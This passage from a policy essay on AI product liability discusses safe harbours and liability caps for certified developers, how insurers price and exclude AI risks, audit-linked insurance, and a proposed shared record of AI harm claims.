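Without some protection, an audit can increase a developer's legal risk. If an auditor finds 30 faults and the developer has fixed only 25 when a patient is hurt, the patient's lawyer has a dated list of the other five, which wouldn't exist if the developer had never hired an auditor. A safe harbour removes this reason to avoid audits. It also lets a small company know what it has to do to release a product without risking bankruptcy.

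When the test is weak, victims bear the losses. The lenient certifier in an earlier section passed 180 of 300 unsafe triage tools. Under a full safe harbour, patients injured by those 180 tools could recover nothing from the developers. A safe harbour would also prevent courts from finding an industry's usual practice inadequate, as the court did in the tugboat case. The industry would then have a strong incentive to keep the standard low.

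It would be better to treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant can rebut. The developer would still benefit from a good audit, and the widow could still win by showing that the auditor never tested heart patients. The certificate should count only for the version and use that the auditor examined, and not at all if the developer concealed a known fault. This gives companies less certainty than immunity would, but it lets people outside the certification scheme challenge a bad standard.

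Some proposals would cap liability instead of removing it. Kierans and colleagues take as a model the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry pays for an accident to the maximum insurance available and helps victims get paid quickly. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers and that a cap could encourage them to adopt rigorous safety practices voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap on payments doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

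A liability cap also weakens a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $3 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected loss. If the law caps liability at $1 billion, the precaution reduces the developer's expected liability by only $500,000 a year, so a developer that counts only its own costs won't take it.

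Defenders of a cap can reply that bankruptcy also limits what a company pays. A company worth $1 billion can't pay $10 billion whatever the law says, and without compulsory insurance its victims might wait years for a fraction of their losses. This is a good argument for requiring insurance or a compensation fund, but a weaker one for capping the liability of a company that could pay more. If legislators adopt a cap, the certificate has to require the $3 million precaution, because liability no longer gives the developer enough reason to take it.

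An American liability cap would not apply to claims against a developer in Europe. The EU's directive forbids national laws that limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive.

### How insurers set a price

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay and adds a loading for its expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year:

premium = expected number of claims × average cost of a claim + loading

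Suppose one policy covers every serious injury from the hospital's triage tool. At 0.48 injuries a year and $800,000 each, expected claims are $384,000 a year. With a 40% loading, the premium is about $538,000. The nurse alert would cost $150,000 and halve both expected claims and the premium, saving the policyholder about $269,000 a year. The hospital would install the alert without a court order, provided the insurer could verify that nurses respond to it.

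But insurers base premiums on claims rather than on harm. If only one in four injured patients claims, the alert saves about $67,000 in premiums and no longer pays for itself, even though it prevents the same number of injuries. Rules that make it easier for victims to claim, such as the EU's new presumptions, should therefore make premiums a better guide to safety.

AI insurers have little loss data. Suppose hospitals using an AI tool each produce about one claim every two years. An insurer covering 20 of them would expect about ten claims a year, and random variation alone would make its estimate of the annual claim rate uncertain by roughly a third in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to a tenth would take about 100 claims, or ten years of data, and the developer would have replaced the tool several times by then. Insurers that pooled claims from 200 hospitals would have about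 100 claims in one year.

The bigger danger for an insurer is that many policyholders rely on the same model. If each of 1,000 hospitals independently has a 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one bad update causes a claim at all 1,000 hospitals, the average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer must be able to pay 1,000 in a single year. It will charge much more for that risk or refuse to cover it.

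### Exclusions, and cover tied to an audit

Some insurers have begun to refuse to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI under some professional and management policies. In Germany, the press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability law could leave gaps in their business clients' existing cover.

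When an insurer excludes a risk, the developer remains liable for it. A small developer without cover may go bankrupt after one serious claim and be unable to pay the victim. A government that strengthens liability should therefore also monitor whether companies can buy insurance. The EU's directive requires the Commission to report on this by December 2030, which is late if insurers are already withdrawing.

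Other firms see a business opportunity in insuring AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and offers insurance to companies that pass an audit against it. Armilla, a Canadian firm, assesses models and arranges cover through Lloyd's of London in case they perform worse than expected. Its head of AI policy co-wrote the interoperability study by Faveri and colleagues.

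Tying insurance to an audit gives the people who set the standard a financial reason to make it strict, because an insurer that covers a bad product has to pay the claims. A certifier collects its fee even if it passes a bad product. Insurers can also require repairs before renewing a policy, which is faster than waiting for a court.

An insurer's incentive to prevent harm extends only to the losses its policy covers. An insurer with a limit of $50 million has no financial reason to distinguish between a $100 million disaster and a $100 billion one. It can also protect itself by excluding a risk instead of reducing it. A company that both writes the standard and sells the cover may be tempted to pass customers too easily while it is trying to grow. Audit-backed insurance looks promising for ordinary losses from AI agents and triage tools, but there is no claims record yet to show that it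 reduces them, and it can't replace regulation of catastrophic risks.

### A shared record of claims

Courts, insurers and regulators ask many of the same questions after an AI system causes harm. A common record could hold the answers, whether the harm happened in a hospital or a bank.

| Field | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| System and exact version | Whether two claims involve the same product, and how many policyholders one fault could affect |
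| Role of each party | Who built, modified, sold and used the system, and how they should divide the payment |
| Failure type | Whether the developer already knew of this kind of error |
| Loss | The injury and its severity grade, with the amount paid in a separate entry |
| Standard followed | Whether certified systems lead to fewer or cheaper claims |
| Amount of use | How often claims arise for each patient, loan or hour of operation |

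Information about which standard a tool followed would be especially valuable. If certified tools had half as many claims per patient as uncertified ones, insurers could offer a discount. The regulator should question whether certification reduces harm if the rates were the same. Careful hospitals may be more likely to buy certified tools, so analysts would need to compare similar hospitals before attributing a lower claim rate to certification.

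Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle to such a record. Companies often settle claims on condition that nobody discusses them, and courts can keep trade secrets from the public. The EU's directive sets up a public database of judgments, but it will contain only final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. Because it will omit settlements and cases that end in lower courts, insurers will learn little from it about how often claims occur.

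A company may have its lawyers commission the investigation of a failure so that the findings are covered by legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. Sharing the findings could forfeit that protection. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers aren't privileged in many EU countries, so a multinational company may avoid writing a frank analysis anywhere. A shared record should therefore include facts such as the system's version and the injury, but leave out lawyers' opinions about fault.

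Differences in law make liability payments hard to compare across countries. The same death may cost an insurer more in a country that compensates families for grief than in one that does not. A wrongly refused loan may lead to a discrimination claim in one country and no claim in another. Recording the harm separately from the payment would let a regulator in one country learn from a claim in another, even when the payments are not comparable.

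Competing American insurers already pool claims data on cars and homes through organisations such as Verisk. They could do the same for AI by requiring policyholders, as a condition of cover, to report each loss, with the system's version and use, to a neutral body that would publish only totals. That would work for triage tools and lending models, which have many users. Readers could identify frontier developers from the totals, so the law would probably have to require those developers to report to a regulator that keeps the details confidential.
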